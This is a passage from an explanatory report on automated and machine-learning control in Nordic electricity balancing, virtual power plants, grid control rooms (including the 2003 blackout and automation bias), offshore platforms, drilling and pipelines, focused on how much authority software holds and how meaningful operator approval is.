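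The algorithm also ordered increases in some places and cuts in others during 77% of quarter-hours, compared with 21% under the operators. This can save money. In the programme's example, area A is short by 51 MW, and extra power there costs €30 per megawatt-hour. Area B has 50 MW too much, and producers there will pay €70 per megawatt-hour to generate less, because they have already sold the power and would save the cost of making it. An operator would let B's surplus cover most of A's shortage and order 1 MW more. The algorithm orders 51 MW more in A and 50 MW less in B, which leaves the grid operators €2,000 an hour better off but changes generation by 101 MW in total instead of 1 MW.

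Human operators don't have to approve the algorithm's choices, but they can still intervene. They can withhold bids from the algorithm, and they order reserves directly when something goes wrong between runs, such as the loss of a power station. The system sends bidders an empty test message every five minutes and leaves out the bids of any company that doesn't answer. If too few bids remain, operators can phone producers.

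It is less clear how much machine learning goes into the requests, because each grid operator has its own forecasting tools. Norway's operator, Statnett, has long used it, and its *Developing and deploying machine learning models for online load forecasts* (2018) describes putting learned demand forecasts into service. A newer Norwegian system affects generators more directly. It predicts the flow on every line, and if a line is close to its limit, it can activate a bid to relieve the line or make a bid unavailable to the market.

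The system needs to know the flow on the undersea cables to Denmark, which depends partly on a balancing auction that hasn't happened yet. Statnett's *Quantifying uncertainty in forecasts* (2026) describes a learned model that forecasts this flow. The model combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The developers also wanted a range around each forecast, so that the system could prepare for several possible flows. They compared ten methods, aiming for a range that would contain the real flow 80% of the time. The best method used separate tree models for the top and bottom of the range. It met the target with an average width of 151 MW, about half the 304 MW that the cables' available capacity alone would imply.

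A narrower range means fewer unnecessary interventions, but with 80% coverage, the flow still falls outside it in about 19 of the day's 96 quarter-hours. Most of these misses are probably harmless, because a line overloads only if it was already close to its limit.

### Frequency and prices since March 2025

According to Statnett's *Report on balancing 2026* (2026), the time grid frequency spent outside the normal band of 49.9 to 50.1 Hz fell from 10,330 minutes in 2024 (about 2% of the year) to 5,094 minutes in 2025 (about 1%). The trials had suggested that it would stay about the same.

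The algorithm may explain only part of the improvement in frequency. *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (Fingrid, 2025), from the Finnish grid operator, also credits the move to 15-minute trading and the arrival of fast batteries. The grid operators also bought more of the faster, automatic reserve for the launch, up to 500 MW in each direction. *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (Statnett, 2025) describes this as protection against the risks of introducing so many new procedures and IT tools. By early 2026 the operators had cut the upward reserve to between 200 and 250 MW, yet *Hvordan blev den måske største krise for VE i Norden stoppet?* (Rikke, 2026) reports that frequency looked even better in 2026. The extra reserve therefore can't explain the whole improvement, but the batteries might explain much of it.

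Prices were a much bigger problem. Svenska kraftnät reported in June 2025 that prices had become higher, more volatile and less predictable. Errors in the algorithm had produced wrong prices in 84 quarter-hours during April and May, about 1.4% of the total, and staff corrected them by hand. The corrections changed what companies paid but couldn't undo the activations, because the generators had already adjusted their output.

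Svenska kraftnät's *Förändrat takpris på balansmarknaden* acknowledges that some price spikes came from imbalances too small to matter to the grid. A human operator would probably have ignored many of these imbalances. In June 2025 Sweden introduced a tolerance of 25 MW (Svenska kraftnät, *Beslut principer för prisjusteringar mFRR EAM*), and Denmark began leaving small imbalances uncorrected. eSett, which settles the region's imbalances, reports in *Nordic Electricity Market* (2026) that Denmark was the only one of the four countries that still had periods with no balancing in either direction in early 2026. It also found that extreme prices became less common in the second quarter of 2026, though Rikke's article says spikes of several thousand euros still occur when the system is under strain.

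The automation has also failed for reasons that had little to do with forecasting. Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026) reports that Finland received no Nordic signal for the faster reserve on 29 March 2026 because data exchange between the grid operators had broken down. On 8 June, southern Sweden ran out of mFRR bids and four gas turbines had to start, according to Flex Wiki's *Svk Driftstörningar 8 Juni 2026*, an unofficial summary of the Swedish operator's notice. A better forecast might have given more warning of the shortage, but the automation had no bids left to activate.

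### Whether the forecast or the optimiser decides

The optimiser arguably makes the decision, and the forecast only informs it. The optimiser compares costs, keeps flows within line limits and picks the plants, while the forecasting model may not have a list of the plants. Similarly, a thermometer affects a heating valve, but few people would say that it controls the heating.

But the optimiser has less freedom than this suggests. Ignoring losses on the lines, its solution has to satisfy

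g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ = D̂

where each g is the output of one plant and D̂ is forecast demand minus forecast wind and solar. The optimiser can divide the total among the plants in many ways, but it can't choose a different total. If the forecast rises by 100 MW and there is enough capacity, the plants will generate 100 MW more. The forecast therefore decides how much to generate, and the optimiser decides where.

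A learned forecast that feeds automatic dispatch has some control authority. The optimiser must use the forecast it is given, as a PID loop must use its setpoint, so its choice isn't a separate, independent decision. The forecast's authority is narrow because it can't target a particular power station, and reserves and later dispatch runs usually limit how long an error lasts. If a dispatcher has the time and information to reject each solution, the forecast is only advisory.

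The thermometer example is a weaker objection than it seems, because a sensor wired into an automatic system has some authority, as the faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX showed. People rarely worry about thermometers because they can check one against another, but they can't check a forecast of demand at two o'clock against actual demand until two o'clock.

Publishing a forecast is different from feeding it to a dispatch program. Elia, Belgium's grid operator, uses machine learning to predict the national imbalance and publishes the results every minute, according to its *Documentation of the methodology used for the system imbalance forecasts* (2022). A battery owner may respond to the forecasts or ignore them, so they can influence how the battery is used but don't control it. The owner's trading software may have considerable authority over the battery.

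### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a large group of small devices that software operates together. Some are already as large as conventional power stations:

| Devices | Who runs them | Reported size | What the software sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home batteries in California | Sunrun, Tesla and others | 535 MW on average over two hours, July 2025 | Commands to discharge |
| Electric cars in Britain | Octopus Energy | About 1,000 MW, early 2024 | Times to start and stop charging |
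| Thermostats and other home devices in the US | Renew Home | Nearly 3,000 MW, 2024 | Temperature changes |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The consultancy Brattle measured the Californian figure in a test of more than 100,000 batteries, and it works out at about 5 kW per battery. The British figure presumably counts what the cars could draw if they all charged at once. Most cars are unplugged or already full at any moment, so the power that Octopus can move is much smaller.

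The learned part of such a system usually predicts things like when people will plug in their cars, how much power a house will use and when prices will be high. An optimiser turns the predictions into a schedule, and a cloud service sends the schedule to the devices. *Calibrated uncertainty quantification for prosumer flexibility aggregation in ancillary service markets* (2026) presents a predictive model for a company that sells household flexibility in the Danish mFRR market. The model estimates how much households would change their consumption in response to prices, with a range of uncertainty, so that the company doesn't promise more than it can deliver. The researchers tested it on synthetic data. Some fleets need almost no learning. In the California test, the companies knew the hours in advance and only had to tell the batteries to discharge.

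Texting people to ask them to turn down their air conditioning is influence, because each of them has to decide to do it, while sending a command that changes their thermostats is control. Customers can normally override the change or leave the programme, but they don't approve each command, and many will be asleep or at work when it arrives.

Limits built into a device restrict what the software can do. A battery's electronics block unsafe charging, and owners can often reserve a minimum charge for power cuts. But these limits don't stop many devices from changing their power use at the same time. If 100,000 cars start charging at 7 kW the moment a cheap night rate begins, demand jumps by 700 MW, more than the forecasting error in the earlier example. British rules therefore require home chargers to delay charging by a random time, up to ten minutes by default, so that demand rises by about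 70 MW a minute instead.

Many of these fleets fall outside the reliability rules for the bulk power system, which mostly cover large plants connected to high-voltage lines. A 5 kW battery on a local line is thousands of times too small to be covered. The rules mostly apply megawatt thresholds to each site separately, but a bad software update could affect 100,000 sites at once.

### Batteries that trade automatically

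Software often trades on behalf of large grid batteries. Tesla's Autobidder, which has run the 150 MW Hornsdale battery in South Australia, forecasts prices and submits bids to charge or discharge. The market's dispatch program accepts or rejects each bid, but the software sets the price. If it offers power far below other sellers' prices, the market will almost certainly accept, and the battery will discharge. Such a bid therefore works much like a command, unless the transmission lines are full or too many others have bid just as low.

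A battery can also act without a bid. Companies that trade power pay or are paid for any difference between what they planned and what they delivered. When the grid is short of power and the price for these differences is high, a battery can earn money by discharging more than planned. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, call this passive balancing and find that it happens even where the law forbids it. It can help because cheap batteries may fix a shortage before the grid operator has to call on expensive reserves.

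Batteries that respond to the same price can overreact together. Suppose a region is short by 200 MW and ten battery owners see the same high price. If each owner's software discharges an extra 50 MW, the region has a 300 MW surplus. The price then collapses, and the software may switch the batteries to charging and create a new shortage. Each decision is sensible for the battery's owner, but the grid operator approves none of them. Tolstrup and colleagues recommend clear and timely price information, which would help smaller companies respond usefully but could also make their responses more alike. How the grid operator sets the price therefore matters as much as how quickly it publishes it.

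### Solar inverters and the cloud

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the manufacturer's cloud service, which shows owners how much power their panels produce and may also let the manufacturer change settings or install new software. In 2015, Enphase used such a connection to change the settings of about 800,000 small inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in one day, so that they would stay connected during grid disturbances.

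A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the trade body SolarPower Europe found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over 3,000 MW of inverters in Europe. It estimated that an attacker who controlled 3,000 MW could seriously disturb the European grid.

A cloud service that can switch off inverters has control authority over them even if a person or a simple script, rather than a machine-learning model, sends every command. If a manufacturer let a learned model choose the settings, the model would gain that authority through the existing connection, without anyone visiting the inverters.

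## Operator approval and dependence on control-room software

Most grid software that uses machine learning leaves the final decision to a person. The person's approval is an independent decision only if they can really refuse, and in a control room their ability to refuse depends heavily on other software. Operators can't see the grid directly, so they rely on their screens to know its condition. If the screens are wrong or out of date, even a careful operator may approve a bad plan or reject a good one.

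### What an operator sees

The displays of an energy management system (EMS) show readings that SCADA collects from substations, such as voltages, power flows and whether each breaker is open or closed. Some readings are missing and others disagree slightly, so the state estimator works out the most likely condition of the grid, usually by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors:

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

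Here zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the grid is in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two take it out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 MW and 45 MW out, so at least one reading is wrong. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 101.7 MW in, and 58.3 MW and 43.3 MW out. If one outgoing meter fails, the program can estimate its reading from the other two.

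The estimator also needs correct data on which lines are in service. Two identical lines sharing 100 MW should carry 50 MW each. If one has tripped but the software still models it as connected, the meters read 100 and 0, and no state of the modelled grid fits those readings. The estimator then reports a large mismatch or fails to find a solution. Contingency analysis, which simulates further failures, normally starts from the estimator's result, so it fails too.

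Operators use alarms to decide where to look. A status alarm signals that a device such as a breaker has changed position, and a limit alarm signals that a measurement is outside its permitted range. Because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, operators tend to treat the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### The August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. According to The Register (2004), the final official report listed a silent alarm failure at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy as one of the direct causes. The investigators' report, U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives the sequence in local time:

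| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | The state estimator at MISO, the regional coordinator, reports a large mismatch |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generator in northern Ohio trips | FirstEnergy doesn't check whether the grid could survive another loss |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones at 14:32 |
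| 14:41 to 14:54 | | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | No alarm; MISO phones at 15:36 about an overload |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good | |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms aren't working |
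| 16:06 | The cascade begins | |

The three lines failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, but each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The investigators' simulations suggest that just before 15:05 the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible events. After the first line failed, two of those events would have caused serious overloads. NERC's policy gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't know they needed to.

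The alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. After the restart, diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running, so IT staff thought they had fixed the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. FirstEnergy also had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. Engineers at GE, the software's supplier, later traced the stall to a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes use the same data with particular timing. GE said the software had previously run for more than three million hours without triggering it.

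Most of the EMS still worked. It still collected correct readings, and operators could control equipment through it. They could have found the open breakers by checking the screens one at a time, but they had no reason to look. When the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, reported the 14:27 trip, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it didn't match FirstEnergy's own information. Several paper charts also went flat when the servers stopped, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

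Automatic generation control ran on the same servers and stopped twice, for about 15 minutes each time, but investigators found no effect on the blackout. The failure of the alarm software did much more harm. Although that software had no control authority, operators with full authority over the grid relied on it to know when to act.

MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but its state estimator had failed because the software showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs to fix the problem, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. The estimator then failed again because a second line had the wrong status, and full automatic operation resumed only at 16:04. MISO received signals that breakers had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals.

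If the operators had known sooner, they might have prevented the blackout. The investigators' modelling suggests that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the next major line, Sammis–Star, in service. The operators had the authority to do this, and NERC's policies required it in an emergency.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation. That is fair, since FirstEnergy hadn't trimmed the trees or prepared for the loss of its alarms. It also means a company can't make operator approval safe just by buying more reliable software.

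### EMS failures since 2003

Control-room software still fails fairly often. Grid companies reported 521 energy management system (EMS) events to NERC between October 2013 and April 2019, according to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020*. That is about eight a month across North America. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number may be higher, but the count includes partial failures, most of which are much less dangerous than an unnoticed failure during a heatwave. If operators know that a tool is down, they can phone neighbouring control rooms, send staff to substations or run the grid more cautiously.

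Switching to backup equipment can still cause problems. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* announced guidance on a SCADA failover event, in which a system switches from its main computer to a backup.

### Alarm floods

Too many alarms can leave operators almost as badly informed as too few. Guidance for the process industries, mainly the EEMUA 191 guide and the ISA-18.2 standard, treats about 150 alarms a day per operator (roughly six an hour) as acceptable and about 300 (roughly twelve an hour) as the maximum manageable. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood.

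Real alarm floods can be far worse. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms. That is one every 2.4 seconds, so they could hardly have read them all, let alone worked out which mattered.

By this standard, each dispatcher in Shenzhen had five times the acceptable number of alarms before the Lingxi model began filtering them. The filtering helps, but it also makes a silent failure harder to spot. An operator who normally gets 30 alarms an hour will notice ten minutes of silence, while one who gets two an hour probably won't. A regular test alarm would help, like the empty messages that the Nordic balancing system sends to bidders.

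### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for other information and thinking carefully. It can lead people to follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the computer didn't report it, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges, and half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

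*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment closer to industrial control. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process with software that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. They generally checked too little information to verify its advice, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had seen the software fail during training checked more, though still not always enough. This suggests that companies should show operators realistic failures of a new tool before the operators rely on it.

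Software that performs consistently can be harder to supervise than erratic software. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 24 people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They caught about 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant.

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong advice from software, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. In Dratsch et al. (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46% in the most experienced group and from 80% to 20% in the least experienced.

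Relying on software can also erode the skills that operators need when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Grid operators do mostly mental work, so they may be more exposed to this kind of loss.

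None of these participants were grid operators. Operators work in teams and train for emergencies, so the percentages may not carry over to them. Controlled experiments with working grid operators seem to be rare, and much of the recent research observes them instead. For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched operators at TenneT and found that they had to piece together information from many separate tools. When forecasts were wrong, they had to search those tools for a remedy under time pressure. Koster's thesis is a design study and doesn't measure how often operators accept bad advice.

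### What makes approval meaningful

An operator needs enough time to judge a recommendation. In the 2003 blackout, American Electric Power asked PJM at 15:35 to begin arranging a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Most such cuts were between 25 and 50 MW, so operators stopped to confirm why this one was so large. The line failed six minutes after the request. Their caution was reasonable, and it did little harm because the investigators found that the cut would barely have helped. The line was mainly carrying power to local customers.

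Operators also need information that doesn't come from the system giving the advice. If an AI bases a switching plan on the state estimator, and the operator checks the plan on a display that uses the same estimator, a wrong line status will affect both the plan and the check. A breaker reading directly from the substation, or a call to a neighbouring utility, is a better check. These checks fail if the operator isn't willing to believe them, as happened at FirstEnergy.

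The operator must also be able to do something other than what the software recommends, which takes authority, working controls and enough skill to find an alternative. If management requires a report after every rejection but never after an acceptance, operators will soon learn to accept the recommendations.

Finally, the company should record rejections, the reasons for them and what happened afterwards. Suppose software makes 60 recommendations an hour. That is ten times the acceptable alarm rate in industry guidance, and it leaves the operator at most one minute for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can check only 20 an hour and must accept or reject the other 40 without one. If the operator accepts those 40, the software effectively has control authority over them.

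The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how well an operator catches bad recommendations. If the software makes 480 recommendations over an eight-hour shift and the operator rejects five, the acceptance rate is about 99%. The operator may have caught the only five bad ones. The rate would be the same if 48 were bad and the operator had stopped reading them and rejected five at random, but then, on average, more than 47 of the 48 would get through.

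To tell these cases apart, the company could have engineers review a random sample of accepted recommendations. It could also plant bad recommendations among the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test security staff. An operator who rejects 18 of 20 planted errors is really reviewing the recommendations, but a review that catches only one is nearly worthless. On a live grid, the software would have to block planted recommendations from reaching any equipment. A simulator is safer, but operators may be more alert there because they know it is a test.

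### The case for better tools

The opposing view, taken in NERC's 2024 white paper on AI, is that good software gives operators more time to think. ERCOT argues that machine-learning decision support could help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation that included data overload and operators' mental workload among the problems AI might ease.

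The 2003 blackout partly supports this view, because the operators had too little help. If MISO's state estimator had been running with the correct line statuses, it could have warned of the danger soon after 15:05. A fairly simple program could also have detected that several charts had gone flat at once.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the software moved from analysing information to choosing actions. That is a good reason to start with tools that help operators understand the grid, and to be more careful with tools that recommend what to do.

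Even a tool that only organises information can make errors harder to notice, though. TenneT and other grid companies are working on Hypervision, a concept for combining operators' scattered tools in one AI-based interface. According to Koster, it could become operators' only interface with the grid and would reduce the need to cross-check one system against another. That would save a lot of effort on ordinary days, but cross-checking is also how operators discover that a system is wrong, so they would need a separate source of readings. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US laboratory that developed eGridGPT, lists a reluctance to oversimplify among the principles of reliable organisations, which an AI summary of the grid could easily work against.

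### New York's inquiry

New York launched an audit of AI use by electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026, according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The audit is at an early stage, and the warning about growing dependency on AI is a reason for it rather than a finding. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes an order giving utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The state's Public Service Commission will then compare those policies with accepted AI governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include made-up answers, cyberattacks, configuration errors and software that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

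New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Most of the uses made public so far, such as inspecting equipment, predicting outages and serving customers, are far from direct control. In Connecticut, the attorney general and the consumer counsel have petitioned for a similar investigation, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*.

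An inventory is a sensible start, but a utility could truthfully report that a person approves every recommendation even if that person never rejects one. The commission would learn more about how much operators depend on the software if it also asked how often they reject the software's advice and how well they cope when the software is switched off.

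## Unmanned platforms, remote operations centres and pipelines

Some offshore oil and gas platforms have nobody on board, and their operators work in offices on land. A grid operator who distrusts a screen can send someone to look at the substation, but these operators have nobody on the platform to check. Having no people on site, controlling equipment from a distance, and letting a learned system control it are three different things, and calling such a platform autonomous confuses them. A platform with no crew can operate without any machine learning, while the learned controller at ENEOS moves valves in a staffed plant.

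### Four Norwegian developments

Norway has the best-documented examples, largely because its offshore safety regulator, Havtil, publishes its audits.

| Installation | Who gives commands | People on board | If the link to the control room fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valemon (Equinor) | Operators in Bergen | A maintenance shift for two weeks in every six | Designed to shut down automatically |
| Oseberg H (Equinor) | Operators on a neighbouring platform complex | Maintenance campaigns, planned for once or twice a year | Presumably closes its wells automatically |
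| Ivar Aasen (Aker BP) | Operators in Trondheim | About 70 before the move to shore control | Crew have a second control room on board |
| Yggdrasil (Aker BP), due to start in 2027 | Operators in Stavanger | Two platforms normally empty, one staffed at first | Emergency shutdown system is meant to reach a safe state |

Equinor has run the Valemon gas platform from shore since 2017. *Remote operation of Valemon* (Gjertsen, 2016) describes two permanent communication routes and more than 150 cameras, which partly replace workers' inspection rounds. Between maintenance periods, a team of five flies in from the Kvitebjørn platform to make simple repairs and reset equipment.

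With so few visits, the automatic protection has to work. Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026) reports that staff had bypassed a low-pressure trip on the water injection system for several years to avoid repeated shutdowns. Less water was flowing than before, so the normal pressure had drifted close to the trip point. Staff hadn't assessed whether the platform still needed the trip or whether a different trip point would do. The Bergen operators also watch 11 floating wind turbines through a separate alarm system, and Equinor hadn't worked out how many alarms the two systems produced together.

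Oseberg H is an unmanned platform operated from the Oseberg Field Centre, which is also offshore. Maintenance workers live on a ship and cross to the platform by gangway. On 30 May 2025 the gangway lost hydraulic pressure at 13:31 and began scraping against the platform's railings. Havtil found that radio calls to the Field Centre went unanswered, so a manager on the ship called the platform manager at the Field Centre on Microsoft Teams at 13:36. Ten minutes later, after a report of sparks, the platform manager ordered a shutdown and released the pressure in the equipment. A helicopter evacuated all 18 workers. The platform manager had full authority over Oseberg H throughout, but needed someone at the site to report the danger.

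Ivar Aasen, by contrast, is a staffed platform under remote control. It has been controlled from Trondheim since January 2019, and according to Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*, it was built with identical control rooms on board and on land. AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land* put the crew at about 70 before the move, including four control-room operators. The move changed where a few people worked but didn't transfer any of their decisions to software.

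Yggdrasil will go furthest. Its Munin platform has no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck. In Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), Aker BP manager Kristian Bay Næss says operators in Stavanger will be able to start, run and shut down the whole process plant without anyone offshore touching it. AI will support maintenance and planning from the first day, but Næss describes a high degree of autonomy as a long-term ambition. None of the four appears to use a learned system to control production.

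### Starting a plant with one button

Yggdrasil relies heavily on conventional automation. Aker BP has identified about 1,800 automatic sequences, mostly for work on wells. A sequence might open a small valve, wait for the pressure on both sides of a larger valve to equalise, and then open the larger one. The operator makes a single decision, and the software then carries out the many steps that an engineer specified beforehand.

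Eventually, two operators will run the field and deal with any emergencies. Havtil found in May 2026 that Aker BP had no formal criteria for developing, testing and using the sequences. Staff had tested individual sequences in a simulator, but had not tested how operators would cope with several running at once.

Equinor's experience at Johan Sverdrup, a large staffed field, suggests that this is a real problem. A system called One Button Startup saved time there, but its main sequences worked badly and operators had to search for the ones that had stopped. According to Havtil, the operators lost their overview of the plant and gave up using central parts of the system. They also received about six new alarms every ten minutes in normal operation, against Equinor's limit of four. That is 864 a day, or 288 for each of the three operators on duty if shared equally, just under the maximum of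 300 in industry guidance. A power failure could produce thousands. Havtil (2026) ordered Equinor to reduce the alarm rate by 31 August 2027.

These sequences are fixed, and anyone with the documents can read them. If operators lose track of them, they will probably find a learned controller even harder to follow, unless its displays are much better.

### Automated drilling

Automated drilling gives software more direct control. A driller has to choose how hard to press the bit into the rock, how fast to turn it and how much drilling fluid, or mud, to pump. The pressure of the mud must be high enough to keep oil and gas out of the well but low enough not to crack the rock. In a mud column of density ρ and vertical depth h, the pressure at the bottom is

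p = ρgh

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With mud of 1,300 kg/m³ at 3,000 metres, this gives about 383 bar. Suppose the fluids in the rock are at 370 bar and the rock cracks at 400. Pulling the pipe out too quickly creates suction, and if that lowers the pressure by more than 13 bar, oil or gas can enter the well. Starting the pumps too abruptly could push the pressure over 400.

Drilltronics, from the Norwegian company Sekal, uses physical models to calculate limits of this kind and keep the machinery within them. NOVOS, from the equipment maker NOV, carries out sequences of drilling operations that the crew set up. Both have control authority, since the crew supervise and can step in but don't approve each movement. Neither needs machine learning. Offshore's *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (2026) describes a 2025 Equinor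 campaign in which software adjusted drilling settings as well conditions changed. That software also used physics-based models.

The term "AI" is broader in official use. *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation by a Havtil engineer (Lootz, 2026), lists automated drilling and remotely operated cranes as examples of AI used for control and monitoring. Like CISA's definition of AI, the list includes a lot of ordinary automation.

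Steering the drill is a clearer case of learned control. In 2024 the oilfield services company SLB launched software that interprets measurements of the surrounding rock and changes the course of the well by itself. SLB reported 25 such changes on a well in Ecuador. Engineers still choose the target, and separate equipment protects against a blowout. A bad steering decision would most likely cause the well to miss some of the oil, although a well that strays far enough can hit another well.

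Havtil's main objection is that companies haven't shown the automation is fit for use. Vår Energi, a Norwegian oil company, had no process for qualifying new technology and accepted suppliers' own assessments of NOVOS and Drilltronics. It expected crews to intervene if something went wrong, but Havtil had found in earlier audits that the displays often didn't give crews the information they needed to intervene effectively. In February 2026, Havtil ordered Vår Energi to set criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling systems before deploying them (Havtil, 2026).

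Equinor had received a similar order about NOVOS in 2022. Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025) describes how the system then spread to more rigs while Equinor still rated it only "ready for first use". The new order barred further installations from using it until Equinor had shown that it met the rules. NOVOS may have been safe all along, but three years of use on more and more rigs is inconsistent with a rating of "ready for first use".

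A better handover from automatic to manual control might help crews. Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* describes research at the Norwegian institute NORCE on a temporary safe state between the two. For instance, the software might lift the bit off the bottom of the well and keep the mud circulating while the driller works out what has happened. An abrupt shutdown would give the driller less time, and stopping everything can itself be dangerous in drilling.

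In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, engineer Elisabeth Lootz says many companies across the industry also rely on a person to notice and correct AI failures, despite research showing that people do this poorly. Companies had reported no AI incidents to Havtil by then, and nobody had investigated one. This is weak evidence of safety, because the industry had no criteria for what to report. If an AI misjudged a well and the driller corrected it, the company might record the event as a drilling problem or not record it at all.

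### Gas lift, pumps and compressors

Once a well is producing, software can adjust it for years. Many older wells need gas lift, in which operators inject gas to make the column of oil lighter so that it flows to the surface. The supply of gas is limited. If another 1,000 m³ a day would yield 40 extra barrels from one well and only 15 from another, the gas should go to the first. A model can learn how each well's output responds to gas. This response changes as the reservoir empties, and beyond a certain point extra gas reduces output.

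RoboWell, which the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC uses with its technology partner AIQ, is probably the best-known learned system for this job. ADNOC reports savings of up to 30% in lift gas. It describes wells that adjust themselves to changing conditions, first onshore and later offshore, which implies that RoboWell has control authority. ADNOC has said much less about the operating envelope than about the savings, so it is hard to judge how far the software could change a well's settings before a person or a fixed limit stopped it.

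Onshore well pumps have been automated more gradually. For decades, simple controllers have stopped a pump when the well runs dry. The Canadian company Ambyint sells software that works out better pump speeds from operating data, and customers can either approve each change or let the software make changes itself within limits.

Machine-learning software more often monitors compressors than controls them. OE Digital's *Equinor's AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* (2026) reports that Equinor uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through about 24,000 sensors. An optimiser can also recommend how several compressors should share the load. The most urgent task is preventing gas from surging backwards through the machine. A fast conventional control loop does this by opening a recycle valve, and there is little reason to give that task to a learned model.

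### Pipeline control rooms

Pipelines have been controlled remotely for much longer than offshore platforms. A controller in a control room watches pressures and flows along hundreds of kilometres of pipe, starts and stops pumps or compressors, and opens and closes valves. US federal rules define a controller as a qualified individual who has operational authority and accountability for these functions. Software can't be the controller under that definition, but it can act automatically. Pump stations, for example, have long had local logic that stops a pump when the pressure gets too high.

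The rules for control rooms are 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids. A company must write down what its controllers may decide in normal running and emergencies. It must check that displays match the equipment after changes, test its backup SCADA system every year, and arrange shifts so controllers can get eight hours of sleep. Each month, it must also review any safety-related readings that staff have overridden or whose alarms they have turned off, the kind of lapse Havtil found at Valemon. The rules don't mention machine learning. A company that let a learned system start pumps would still need a controller who was responsible for them and had enough information to know what the system was doing.

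Leak detection usually starts with a volume balance:

missing volume = volume in − volume out − increase in the pipe's contents

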